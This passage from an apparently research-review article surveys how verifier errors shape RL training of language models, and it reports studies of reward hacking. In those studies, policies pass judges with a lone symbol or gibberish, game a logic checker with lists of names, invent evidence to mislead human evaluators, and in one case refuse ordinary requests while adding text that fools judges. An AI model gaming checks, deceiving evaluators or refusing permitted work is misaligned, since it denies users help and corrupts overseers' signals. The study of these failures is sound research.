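Developers often have a reliable verifier that takes too many resources to use all the time. The researchers simulated this by using a perfect verifier for some training steps and the faulty one for the rest.

For the faults that caused a plateau, using the perfect verifier once every 10 steps mostly turned the plateau into a delay. For "python", the same schedule only slowed the collapse slightly. Preventing the collapse required the perfect verifier on every second step.

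In most cases, the false positive rate still rose to 100% because the policy learned to combine the trigger with correct working. Once every answer contained the trigger, the faulty verifier gave them all the same reward, so the policy learned only from the steps with the perfect verifier. With "python", the faulty verifier kept rewarding a way of answering that conflicted with correct working, so the occasional steps with the perfect verifier had to counteract this as well as teach arithmetic.

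This doesn't repair the verifier. A policy that still includes the trigger in every answer will pass whether its answers are right or wrong, so the faulty verifier's scores can't be used to evaluate it afterwards.

### Initial error rates as predictors

These experiments show that a verifier's overall error rate at the start of training isn't enough to predict the result. However, a phrase's frequency and conditional advantage, both measured before training, accounted for much of the difference in results between the 51 phrases. To use these measurements, a developer would need to know the triggers in advance and have a trusted verifier to score a sample of answers.

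*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested a similar prediction on language-model judges with flaws that nobody had planted. Some of these judges accept a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. The researchers measured how often each judge accepted 14 such patterns and how often the starting policy wrote them. They define a pattern's exposure as the product of these two rates and the number of answers per training step.

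The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 of these runs, and the pattern that the policy wrote most often came first in only 2. Policies exploited patterns only on hard problems, where an answer containing an accepted pattern was often the only rewarded answer in its group and so had a large advantage.

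A comparison of two related judges again shows that accuracy can be misleading. The more accurate judge (97.9% against 93.3%) accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in one of three.

Exposure alone doesn't predict which errors will spread, though. In the three-group example, ordinary wrong answers start with eight times the trigger's exposure (7.9% of answers against 1%), but they disappear because the verifier accepts them less often than the average answer. Exposure also didn't predict later changes in several runs, where a second pattern replaced the first because the judge accepted it more often. The trigger eventually replaces correct answers in the example for the same reason.

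Predicting when exploitation will take over is harder. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs on coding problems with two known loopholes. A policy that exploited a loophole more often at the start could take longer to reach the point of exploiting it in half of its answers. The timing also depended on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers per problem. Even with identical settings, chance made the median time for five runs differ from that for five others by 24% on average.

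Lyu and colleagues did find a strong link between exposure and timing, with a rank correlation of −0.84. The two results are compatible because Lyu and colleagues kept most of the training settings fixed, while Deng and colleagues varied them. Initial rates are therefore more useful for finding a verifier's most dangerous flaw than for estimating how long a training run will be safe.

### Limits of planted faults

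Planting faults lets researchers isolate the effect of each one, but it makes the faults unusually simple. Most of those planted in *Delay, Plateau, Or Collapse* worked every time and on every problem. The paper notes that real verifiers may have several faults at once, and that these may depend on the prompt as well as the answer. All its experiments used one arithmetic task, so the losses may be larger or smaller for code or essays.

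A verifier error can do much more harm if a policy can trigger it the same way on many prompts. Li and colleagues trained a very small model on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted one wrong answer to each problem. They kept the false positive rate the same and changed only how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of the accepted answers to a typical problem were wrong. After training, this share fell to 2.5% when every problem had its own wrong answer, but rose to 16% when all the problems shared one. Final accuracy was 97% in the first case and 84% in the second.

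The difference arises because all the problems update the same model. If the verifier accepts a certain wrong answer on only one problem, training on the other 63 teaches the model not to give it. Nothing in training discourages that answer if the verifier accepts it on every problem. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the ten runs with a shared wrong answer ranged from 2% to 56% and their median was slightly below the starting level. With a larger learning rate, however, accepted errors increased in all ten.

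Planted triggers that work on every problem may exaggerate the danger from some real verifiers. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that a weak test suite usually accepts a particular wrong program for a particular task. Such errors are systematic, but a policy can't exploit the same one on other problems. A phrase that fools a language-model judge on most problems is much more like a planted trigger.

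The experiments also made the triggers easy to find. Each phrase tested on OLMo appeared in at least 5% of the model's answers before training. Lyu and colleagues found that only 19 of 174,760 answers from their untrained policy matched any of the 14 patterns, so they taught the policy to write the patterns before training began. In three runs without this preparation, the policy did not exploit the flaw within 300 steps. A more capable policy, or one trained for longer, might still find such a flaw. The three-group example shows that a trigger's rarity gives little protection once training has started to reinforce it.

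## The errors real verifiers make, and how they shift during training

Researchers deliberately added most of the faults described so far. In the verifiers that developers use in practice, the most common kind of error depends on what the verifier checks. Answer checkers usually err by rejecting correct answers, while test suites and language-model judges usually err by accepting wrong ones.

### Answer checkers

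*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) measures false negatives without asking anyone to judge answers. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal, so any rejection is an error. The table shows how often four checkers accepted the rewrites. Two of the checkers are the same library, math-verify, with different settings. LaTeX is the usual notation for typing formulas.

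| Checker | Rewrites accepted | Largest cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Text clean-up and comparison, from DeepSeek's mathematics work | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Three stages (text, then number, then algebra) | 87.3% | Crashes on unreduced fractions |
| math-verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation |
| math-verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation |

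Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in the third row. The checker could accept an expression but reject it when a full stop was added. The two math-verify settings disagreed on half of the rewrites, so if a paper names the library without its settings, readers can tell almost nothing about the verifier's error rate.

These rates cover only the forms that each checker is meant to handle, and policies don't write all those forms equally often. Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker had a false negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives on real answers to MATH-500. Rule-based checkers did worse on general science questions, where they recognised only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

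Wrong answers seldom match the key by accident, so false positives are rare, but they do occur. The three-stage checker allows a relative error of 0.01%, so it accepts 10,001 when the key is 10,000. Xin tested it with answers that were off by one. The false positive rate was 16% overall, but 0% when the correct answer was below 10,000 and 100% when it was 10,000 or more. A policy can't affect how large the correct answer is, but training with this checker would reward off-by-one mistakes on every problem with an answer that large.

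### Test suites

Passing tests shows only that a program works on the tested inputs. Suppose a function finds the largest number in a list by keeping a running maximum that starts at zero. It gives the wrong answer when every number in the list is negative, but it passes all its tests if none of them uses such a list.

Most measurements of this problem use SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a reported issue in real software. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests and reran the patches of the 30 best agents. About 20% of the patches that had passed now failed, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an auditor wrote new tests to distinguish each passing patch from the reference patch, and overturned 26.8% of the passes.

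Those figures are shares of patches, while others are shares of tasks on which at least one wrong patch passes. Gupta and Joshi cite Rajan (2026), who had an attacker search for such patches and found one on 28.5% of the sampled tasks, or 18.4% when the attacker had a single attempt. *RoboBugBench* (2026) cites a figure of 77%. The share of tasks can only grow as people search harder, so these are all lower bounds. The share of patches corresponds to quality, since it measures how often agents get a wrong patch accepted without trying to, while the share of tasks corresponds to robustness, since it measures how much a policy could exploit if it learned to look for such patches.

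Test suites also reject correct programs. According to *RoboBugBench*, the screening for SWE-bench Verified flagged 61.1% of 1,699 tasks for unfair tests, and 500 tasks were kept. Stronger tests can reintroduce this problem. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that Yu and colleagues checked their own new tests and found 53 tasks where the tests required behavior specific to the reference patch. They revised or removed those tests before reporting their results.

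Without such a check, stronger tests can exaggerate how many wrong programs got through. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* examined 2,821 programs that had earned a reward in training but failed an extended test suite. Only 47.6% were verifiably wrong. Many of the others failed because of defects in the extended tests, such as invalid inputs. An earlier version of the audit's criteria put the share at 68.8%. The figure from *SWE-Proof* may also be too high, since a patch can behave differently from the reference and still be a valid fix.

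The effect of a weak test suite also depends on how often the policy writes correct programs. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, ran Qwen3-4B's programs against the public tests of two coding benchmarks. The tests caught similar shares of the wrong programs, 88% on TACO and 91% on CodeContests. Yet 65% of the programs that passed on TACO were wrong, compared with 21% on CodeContests. These figures imply that about 6% of the model's programs were correct on TACO and 25% on CodeContests, which accounts for most of the difference in how many passing programs were wrong.

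### Judges and proof checkers

Language-model judges tend to be too lenient. Gupta and Joshi report that a language-model verifier had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives on MATH-500. The rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives on the same benchmark, so Youden's J is 0.90 for the rules and 0.50 for the model. Some judges approve an answer that is only a colon. Across a set of such empty answers and stock opening phrases, the average false positive rate was 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1.

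Not all verifiers tend to accept wrong answers. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. But the wrong answers in that test were artificially corrupted, and may have been easier to spot than a policy's own mistakes.

Proof checkers have a different weakness. Lean, the best known, checks every step of a proof, but it can only confirm that the proof establishes the formal statement it was given, which may be a wrong translation of the original problem. For example, a theorem about every whole number greater than 5 and less than 3 is trivial to prove because no such number exists. Gupta and Joshi report that Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) ran automatic checks on five Lean benchmarks and got 4,833 findings, of which 398 had mechanical proofs. Some of the faulty statements were empty in this way, which produces false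 positives. Others were impossible to prove, so even a policy that had solved the intended problem would get no reward.

### Errors shared by answers to the same prompt

GRPO compares multiple answers to the same prompt, and those answers tend to look alike. If a verifier can't parse the format they share, it makes the same mistake on all of them.

Suppose six of a policy's eight answers are correct and the checker's false negative rate is 50%. If its errors are independent, it will typically accept three of the six. GRPO then gives those three an advantage of +1.29 and gives the other three correct answers −0.77, the same as the two wrong ones. If the checker instead either rejects all six or accepts all six, half of such groups get no reward and provide no training signal, while the other half are graded correctly. Shared errors therefore reduce the number of useful groups but don't penalize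 correct answers relative to wrong ones, which fits Plesner and colleagues' finding that noise shared by a whole group did less harm than noise on single answers.

Unlike in that experiment, a real checker that can't parse a form rejects it on every pass, and the answers rarely all share one form. If seven correct answers are written as "1/2" and one as "0.5", and the checker accepts only the decimal, GRPO gives the decimal an advantage of +2.65 and each fraction −0.38. The policy then learns to write decimals from updates that could have taught it mathematics.

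Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured how strongly errors cluster in 24,998 groups of eight answers by Qwen2.5-1.5B. The correlation ρ between errors in the same group was 0.53. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into the number of independent answers that would carry as much information about the verifier's errors as k answers in a group:

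$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

For eight answers this gives 1.7, and 64 would count as only 1.9. Averaging over a large group therefore won't reliably cancel a verifier's mistakes.

The correlation varied with the form of the answer, from about 0.09 for trailing spaces to 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. Spacing errors, a large share of the total in Xin's first audit, are therefore mostly scattered. Scattered errors are probably more harmful than correlated ones at the same rate.

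The figure of 0.53 may overstate how much one error causes another. Hard prompts can have more errors than easy ones, and pooling the two produces a correlation even if the errors on each prompt are independent. Xin also computed the errors from rule-based verdicts rather than human labels, and did not train a policy.

### Why error rates change

A false positive rate is an average over the wrong answers that a policy happens to write. If w_k is the share of wrong answers of kind k, and f_k is the share of that kind that the verifier accepts, the false positive rate is

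$$f = \sum_k w_k f_k$$

Each f_k stays the same as long as the verifier does, but training changes the w_k. Suppose a judge accepts 10% of careless mistakes and 80% of wrong answers with a consistent argument. If 90% of the policy's wrong answers are careless and the rest have a consistent argument, the false positive rate is 17%. If training lowers the careless share to 30%, the rate rises to 59%. This happens because the policy makes fewer of the mistakes that the judge is good at catching, even if it hasn't learned to trigger the judge's errors.

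A judge's false positive rate can rise without producing more false positives. If the rate rises from 17% to 59% while the policy goes from 20% to 80% correct, accepted wrong answers fall slightly, from 13.6% of all answers to 11.8%. But if the judge accepts every correct answer, J (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) falls from 0.83 to 0.41, so the policy's remaining mistakes are harder to train away.

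Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Variation in Verification* that a verifier's false positive rate can depend on which model wrote the solution. They had 15 language models solve problems and judge one another's solutions without a reference answer. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. To make the comparison fair, they used problems that every model had answered incorrectly at least once.

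They attribute the difference to the kinds of mistakes the models make. Weak models contradict themselves or make other errors that show on the surface. Strong models tend to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. A separate language model searched the solutions for surface errors and found fewer in those from stronger models.

When the solutions came from strong models, filtering them with GPT-4o, the better judge, helped little more than filtering them with Qwen2.5-7B, and neither helped much.

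False negatives depended more on the problem. Judges often solve the problem themselves and compare results, so they reject correct solutions when their own is wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite the study's finding that judges rejected 49.0% of correct solutions in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. A developer who moves a policy to harder prompts should therefore expect more false negatives from the same judge.

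Zhou and colleagues measured this outside training. Their solvers were separate models that had already been trained, and a single policy may not change in the same way as it improves during training. Their judges also had no answer key, whereas a checker that only compares final answers isn't affected by consistent reasoning.

Rule-based checkers could make more or fewer errors as training proceeds. Huang and colleagues found that these checkers reject more correct answers from stronger models, which write their answers in more varied forms. Within a single training run, however, such rejections may become rarer, as they did with the planted faults.

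### A reward model that fell behind its policy

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, studied the problem during training. Their method, PRIME, adds a process reward model, which scores the steps of an answer as well as its result. The score of each token y_t is

$$r(y_t) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

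where π_φ is the reward model, itself a language model, and π_ref is the model it started from. A token scores well if training has made the reward model more likely to write it at that point. The reward model learns only from whether whole answers are right, so nobody has to label single steps.

This makes it easy to keep the reward model up to date. The researchers either retrain it on each new batch of the policy's answers (online) or train it beforehand and leave it fixed (offline). Gupta and Joshi report that the offline model lost accuracy as training proceeded. The best policy came from an online reward model that began as a copy of the starting policy, even though the researchers also had one already trained on many extra answers. This version of PRIME reached the same training reward with 2.5 times fewer samples than training on final answers alone.

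The policy always received a second reward from an answer key or test suite, so it never depended on the process reward model alone. The online updates relied on the same answer key or test suite, so they can keep a learned verifier accurate only where developers already have another verifier they trust.

### Rewards from the policy's own majority vote

Error rates are least stable when the verifier comes from the policy itself. The simplest case is a model that judges its own answers. Xu and colleagues had Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B look for errors in their own solutions to olympiad problems. Qwen3-4B flagged only 12.5% of its wrong solutions and Qwen3-8B only 8.8%, though nearly every solution they flagged was in fact wrong.

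Majority voting provides a reward without asking a model to judge the answers. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sample 64 answers to each problem, take the most common one as the label, and reward the answers that match it. This requires no answer key, so they can train directly on a benchmark's questions. On the AIME 2024 competition, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 12.9% to 40.2%.

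At the start of training on AIME, the label was right on only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards were right. Suppose ten answers to a problem include the correct one once, a popular wrong one three times, and six other wrong ones once each. The label is the popular wrong answer, but the six other wrong answers don't match it and correctly get zero, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit". Only the remaining four rewards are wrong. The 8% of rewards that were wrong on AIME all fell on the 63% of problems with a wrong label, so even on those problems only about 13% of answers got the wrong reward.

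This accuracy is weaker evidence of a good verifier than it seems, because a verifier that rejects almost every answer is accurate when the policy is rarely right. On a problem with a wrong label, J is negative, as it was with Zhu and Kang's wrong labels, and the rewards push the policy towards the majority's wrong answer. The useful signal comes from problems where the majority is right, and the policy can apply what it learns there to other problems.

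Part of the gain may not come from the votes, since random rewards also raised the Qwen model's scores in Shao and colleagues' experiments. But training on votes raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 48.6% to 63.7%, and random rewards mostly didn't help Llama models. After training, the Qwen model's average accuracy exceeded the starting model's majority-vote accuracy on every benchmark tested. This is possible because new votes replace the old labels as the policy improves.

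### How majority-vote rewards collapse

Lucky hits depend on wrong answers being scattered, and training on the majority vote concentrates the policy's answers on one. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove that if the most common answer to a problem stays the same, the policy ends up giving it every time. For example, suppose a policy gives the correct answer 3% of the time, a popular wrong answer 10% of the time and scattered wrong answers the rest of the time. If each round of training doubles the odds of the popular wrong answer, the policy gives that answer about 78% of the time after five rounds.

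| Round | Correct | Popular wrong answer | Other wrong answers | Rewards that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 10% | 87% | 87% |
| 2 | 2% | 31% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 1% | 64% | 35% | 35% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 88% | 12% | 12% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 97% | 3% | 3% |

The third column is also the average verifier reward, which rises steadily as the rewards become wrong.

He et al. saw the same divergence when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training on majority-vote labels matched or beat training on correct labels. The verifier reward then kept rising while the share of correct rewards and the benchmark scores fell. The researchers varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of answers, but results eventually got worse under nearly every setting. Even with the most stable combination, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

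The theorem doesn't fully explain this. If the policy settled on the starting majority answer to every problem, its accuracy would match the starting majority's, which is usually an improvement. In several runs with other models, the share of correct rewards instead fell close to zero, so correct answers that had initially won the vote must have later lost it. This is probably because training on every problem updates the same model, so bad behavior learned on some problems spreads to the rest.

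The effect of dataset size supports this. Over 600 steps, runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. In one test, the researchers chose 32 problems on which the policy's initial majority answer was almost always wrong. The policy became confident in its wrong answers, but its scores on other benchmarks improved. The researchers suggest that with so few problems, the policy memorizes isolated answers and its general behavior hardly changes. Zuo and colleagues trained on benchmarks of at most 500 problems, which may be why they reported stable gains.

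The accuracy of majority-vote rewards also depended on the starting model. The share of correct rewards fell to nearly zero within 40 steps for Llama-3.1-8B and within 200 steps for Qwen2.5-1.5B. It stayed above 80% for a similar Qwen model that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

A policy can do better as its own verifier when checking is much easier than solving. He and colleagues also trained models to solve Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, and had each model judge its own solutions. Checking a solution takes only arithmetic, while finding one takes search. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200, apparently because the policy was exploiting its own leniency, then recovered and stayed above 50% while the true reward kept rising. The base model achieved this with only one of two judging prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions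 did so with both.

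## Policies that exploited real verifiers

Experiments with planted faults do not show whether a policy would find the flaws in a verifier that developers built in good faith. Several training runs show that policies can find such flaws, although some flawed verifiers did little harm. Several of these studies used a stronger model or a panel of models to supply the true reward, and in one case the policy fooled the stronger model too.

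### A more accurate judge that failed in training

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR's mathematics problems, using GRPO without a KL penalty. A rule-based checker graded the answers, and a 1.5-billion-parameter language model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rechecked the ones the checker rejected. They tried this second model both without further training and after fine-tuning it on about 20,000 of its own judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's.

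Fine-tuning improved the judge on a fixed set of answers. Among answers that the rules had rejected, the judge accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. The fine-tuned judge alone accepted fewer of the correct DeepScaleR answers than the rules did (89.2% against 93.5%). Together they accepted 97.3%, and the published figures imply that they made over a third fewer total mistakes than the rules alone.

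During training, the true reward came from GPT-4o, whose verdicts had closely matched those of two human annotators on 1,000 ordinary answers. The verifier reward stayed close to the true reward for about 450 steps, then surged while the true reward fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or a long run of meaningless text.

The same thing happened on two other sets of training problems. The table shows benchmark accuracy, including results with General-Verifier, a judge of the same size that other researchers trained to check answers.

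| Training problems | Before training | Rules alone | Rules and fine-tuned judge | Rules and General-Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | 41.0% | 55.0% | 55.6% | 57.0% |
| Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | 41.0% | 58.7% | 55.5% | 60.6% |
| WebInstruct-Verified (general science) | 36.4% | 41.4% | 35.9% | 45.0% |

The mathematics figures come from each run's best checkpoint, so they leave out the later collapse. Even so, the fine-tuned judge did worse than the rules alone in two of the three rows.

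Accuracy on the fixed set did not predict exploitation. When combined with the rules, the original judge was almost exactly as accurate as the fine-tuned one. It recognised 96.8% of correct answers, and 98.6% of its acceptances were right, compared with 98.3% after fine-tuning. But the policy trained with the original judge never exploited it and reached 57.3% on the mathematics benchmarks.

The original judge may still have been exploitable, because it sometimes accepts empty or generic answers, as do most judges that write out their reasoning. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to discover this judge's flaws. With xVerify, which gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning, the verifier reward stayed within 0.004 of the true reward throughout training.

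### A logic checker that tests only the labels

A policy can also exploit a verifier that works exactly as written. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, used puzzles about trains. Each puzzle includes descriptions of some trains and their cars, along with a list of which trains are eastbound. The task is to find a rule that distinguishes the eastbound trains from the others, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car".

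Because logically equivalent rules can look different, the usual checker applies the policy's rule to the trains in the puzzle instead of comparing it with an answer key. It accepts the rule if every train gets the right label. But a list of the eastbound trains' names also passes, although it explains nothing and couldn't classify a new train.

Helff and colleagues built a stricter checker that renames all the trains and cars before it applies the rule, so a rule about red cars still works but a list of names fails. They then trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B for about 500 steps, one with each checker, and scored both copies out of 10 with both checkers.

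In the run trained with the usual checker, the verifier reward and the stricter score rose together until about step 250. The verifier reward then kept climbing while the stricter score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points by the end. In the run trained with the stricter checker, the gap stayed near zero. Because the two runs differed only in the verifier, this is unusually direct evidence that the verifier caused the gap, though there was just one run of each kind. The stricter score didn't fall, so the result is closer to the plateaus from planted faults than to a collapse.

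### Weak and strong rubric judges

Medical advice and open-ended science questions have no single right answer, so developers often score responses with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt, such as mentioning a certain side effect. A judge decides which criteria the response meets, and the reward is the share of the total weight that those criteria carry.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). They used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, applying the same rubrics, as the true reward. Before training, the weak judge disagreed with the panel's majority on 17% of the medical criteria and 24% of the science criteria, mostly by giving credit too easily. The strong judge disagreed on 8% of each.

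With the weak judge, the verifier reward rose sharply, but the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate benchmark with rubrics written by doctors, the medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end of training, when it scored 0.316.

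To track the exploitation, the researchers compared checkpoints 25 steps apart. They took the criteria that the judge had started crediting since the previous checkpoint and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected.

| Prompts | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

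Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise on the medical prompts, so it wasn't peculiar to a small policy.

This measure can rise even if the policy doesn't exploit the judge more. Suppose the judge wrongly credits 100 new criteria between each pair of checkpoints, while the number it rightly credits falls from 156 to 54 because the policy has stopped improving. The share of new credits that are wrong then rises from 39% to 65%. The falling HealthBench score is therefore better evidence that the weak judge did harm.

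The weak judge often gave full credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only one of them. It also credited points that an answer only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions.

Training with a stronger judge didn't fix the problems in the rubric itself. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the starting model with the medical policy trained using the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it didn't. It judged the trained policy's answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and only 9% rewarded being correct or leaving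 something out.

Whether this counts as a verifier error depends on what the designers meant to reward. The strong judge was mostly right if they wanted answers that meet the rubric. If they wanted good answers, even a judge that applied the rubric faithfully would produce false positives. Overall quality still fell less with the strong judge than with the weak one. In medicine, it fell by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.26 with the weak judge. In science, it fell by 0.31 points, compared with 1.65. Each setting had only one run.

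### A policy that also fooled the evaluating judge

These comparisons rely on a stronger judge to detect flaws that the training judge missed. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a case where the stronger judge missed them too. Like Gao and colleagues, they treated a large model's scores as the true reward and trained smaller verifiers to imitate them. The large model, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9, and the verifiers were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

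Some of these judges gave a score directly, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating the large model's reasoning. The researchers then trained three policies, one Llama model and two Qwen models, for up to 1,200 steps.

Policies trained with the direct judges showed ordinary overoptimisation. The verifier reward approached its maximum, while the large model's score eventually fell. With bigger judges, the score peaked higher and fell later, but neither bigger judges nor a KL penalty prevented the fall.

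With the reasoning judges, both scores kept rising, which would usually count as success. The large model's score rose fastest after 700 to 1,000 steps. But when the researchers read 100 of the Llama policy's answers, they found that it consistently refused ordinary requests and added text that led judges to rate the refusal as correct. They rewrote the large model's instructions to warn about this pattern, and it still gave the answers high scores.

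The policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge for the chat benchmark Arena Hard v2. In the creative writing section, the policy's answers beat those from Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed it above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini.

How closely a judge agreed with the large model didn't predict which pattern would appear. The table gives the agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure, scaled so that 100 is perfect.

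| Judge used in training | Agreement with the large model | Large model's score for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct | 87.8 | Eventually fell |
| 14B, direct, with rubrics from the large model | 89.7 | Eventually fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Eventually fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned by imitation | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned by imitation | 89.3 | Kept rising |

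A likely explanation is that judges that imitated the large model's reasoning also learned its mistakes, so wrong answers that the small judge accepted tended to be accepted by the large model too. The third and fourth rows support this, because the two judges agreed with the large model equally well but only one had imitated its reasoning. A rising true reward is therefore weak evidence of improvement when the model that assigns it shares errors with the verifier.

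Liu and colleagues' policy fooled the same large model that had held up well as the strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' study. A judge that holds up in one training run may still fail with a different policy, different prompts or more training steps.

### People as verifiers

People can be misled in a similar way. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues measured this on two tasks, using models that are small by current standards. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

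The table shows how PPO training changed the evaluators' judgments. Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The researchers calculated the false positive rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions it got wrong.

| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval, in points | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
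|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model from general chat preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models invented evidence that evaluators found more convincing and argued for wrong answers more consistently. Their incorrect programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions, and often passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on those written before training but still made more mistakes. Models trained on the true reward misled people much less often, so the flawed training rewards probably caused the problem.

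The reward models and the simple tests scored all the answers during training in place of people, and the answers that scored well also persuaded people. The human evaluators were weak verifiers even before training, when they misjudged more than 40% of the reading answers, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The results may not apply to experts with plenty of time.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

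*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found almost no damage from a flawed verifier. It compared the original test suite for 250 Python tasks from MBPP, which has about three tests per task, with a larger suite for the same tasks, which has about 105 per task. The study trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B for 400 steps, five times with each suite, and fixed its main analysis before collecting the data.

The policy trained with the original test suite earned 8.37 points more reward during training than the policy trained with the larger suite. On 292 other tasks, scored with larger test suites, it scored 0.20 points lower. The study's upper bound for this gap was 0.75 points.

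The false positives didn't become much more common either. Programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones made up 14.5% of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Runs of 800 steps with two other small models showed no growth in this share, though the check for growth was sensitive enough to be convincing for only one of the models.

In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests, so GRPO rewarded only wrong programs. But the untrained models already made the same characteristic mistakes on these tasks, at about the same rate among programs that the original tests accepted. Training with the original tests seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the policy to make more of them.

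Training with either suite improved accuracy on the other tasks by only about 2 points, so a loss of 0.75 points would still be about a third of the gain. The result also covers only short tasks and models with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

### What separates the harmful cases

The clearest difference is whether the same trick works on many prompts, which also mattered in Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment. A meaningless answer could pass Huang and colleagues' judge on many mathematics problems, and a list of names passes the logic checker on every puzzle. A weak test suite, by contrast, accepts different wrong programs for different tasks. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong differed from one another, so no single one could become dominant.

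The tricks also differ in whether the policy still learns the real task. A program usually has to do most of what the task requires to pass even three tests, so training on the original suite still teaches programming. But a single symbol is never a correct answer, so a policy that learns to write it stops doing mathematics. In the terms used earlier, this trick has a negative conditional advantage.

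A third factor is whether the policy finds the flaw. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately added eight biases to a judge. Policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps, taking longer when the bias was less related to the task, and never exploited the other two. Policies may also rely on exploits more when honest success is rare. When Helff and colleagues gave their train puzzles to finished models, more than 90% of the answers that passed only the usual checker came from the harder half of the puzzles.

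These differences are hard to separate because the leaky-test study, whose errors were specific to each task, also used smaller models than the other studies. No study has yet trained a large policy for a long time on tests with this kind of natural weakness, so the lack of growth may not hold at a larger scale.

### Exploits carried over from earlier training

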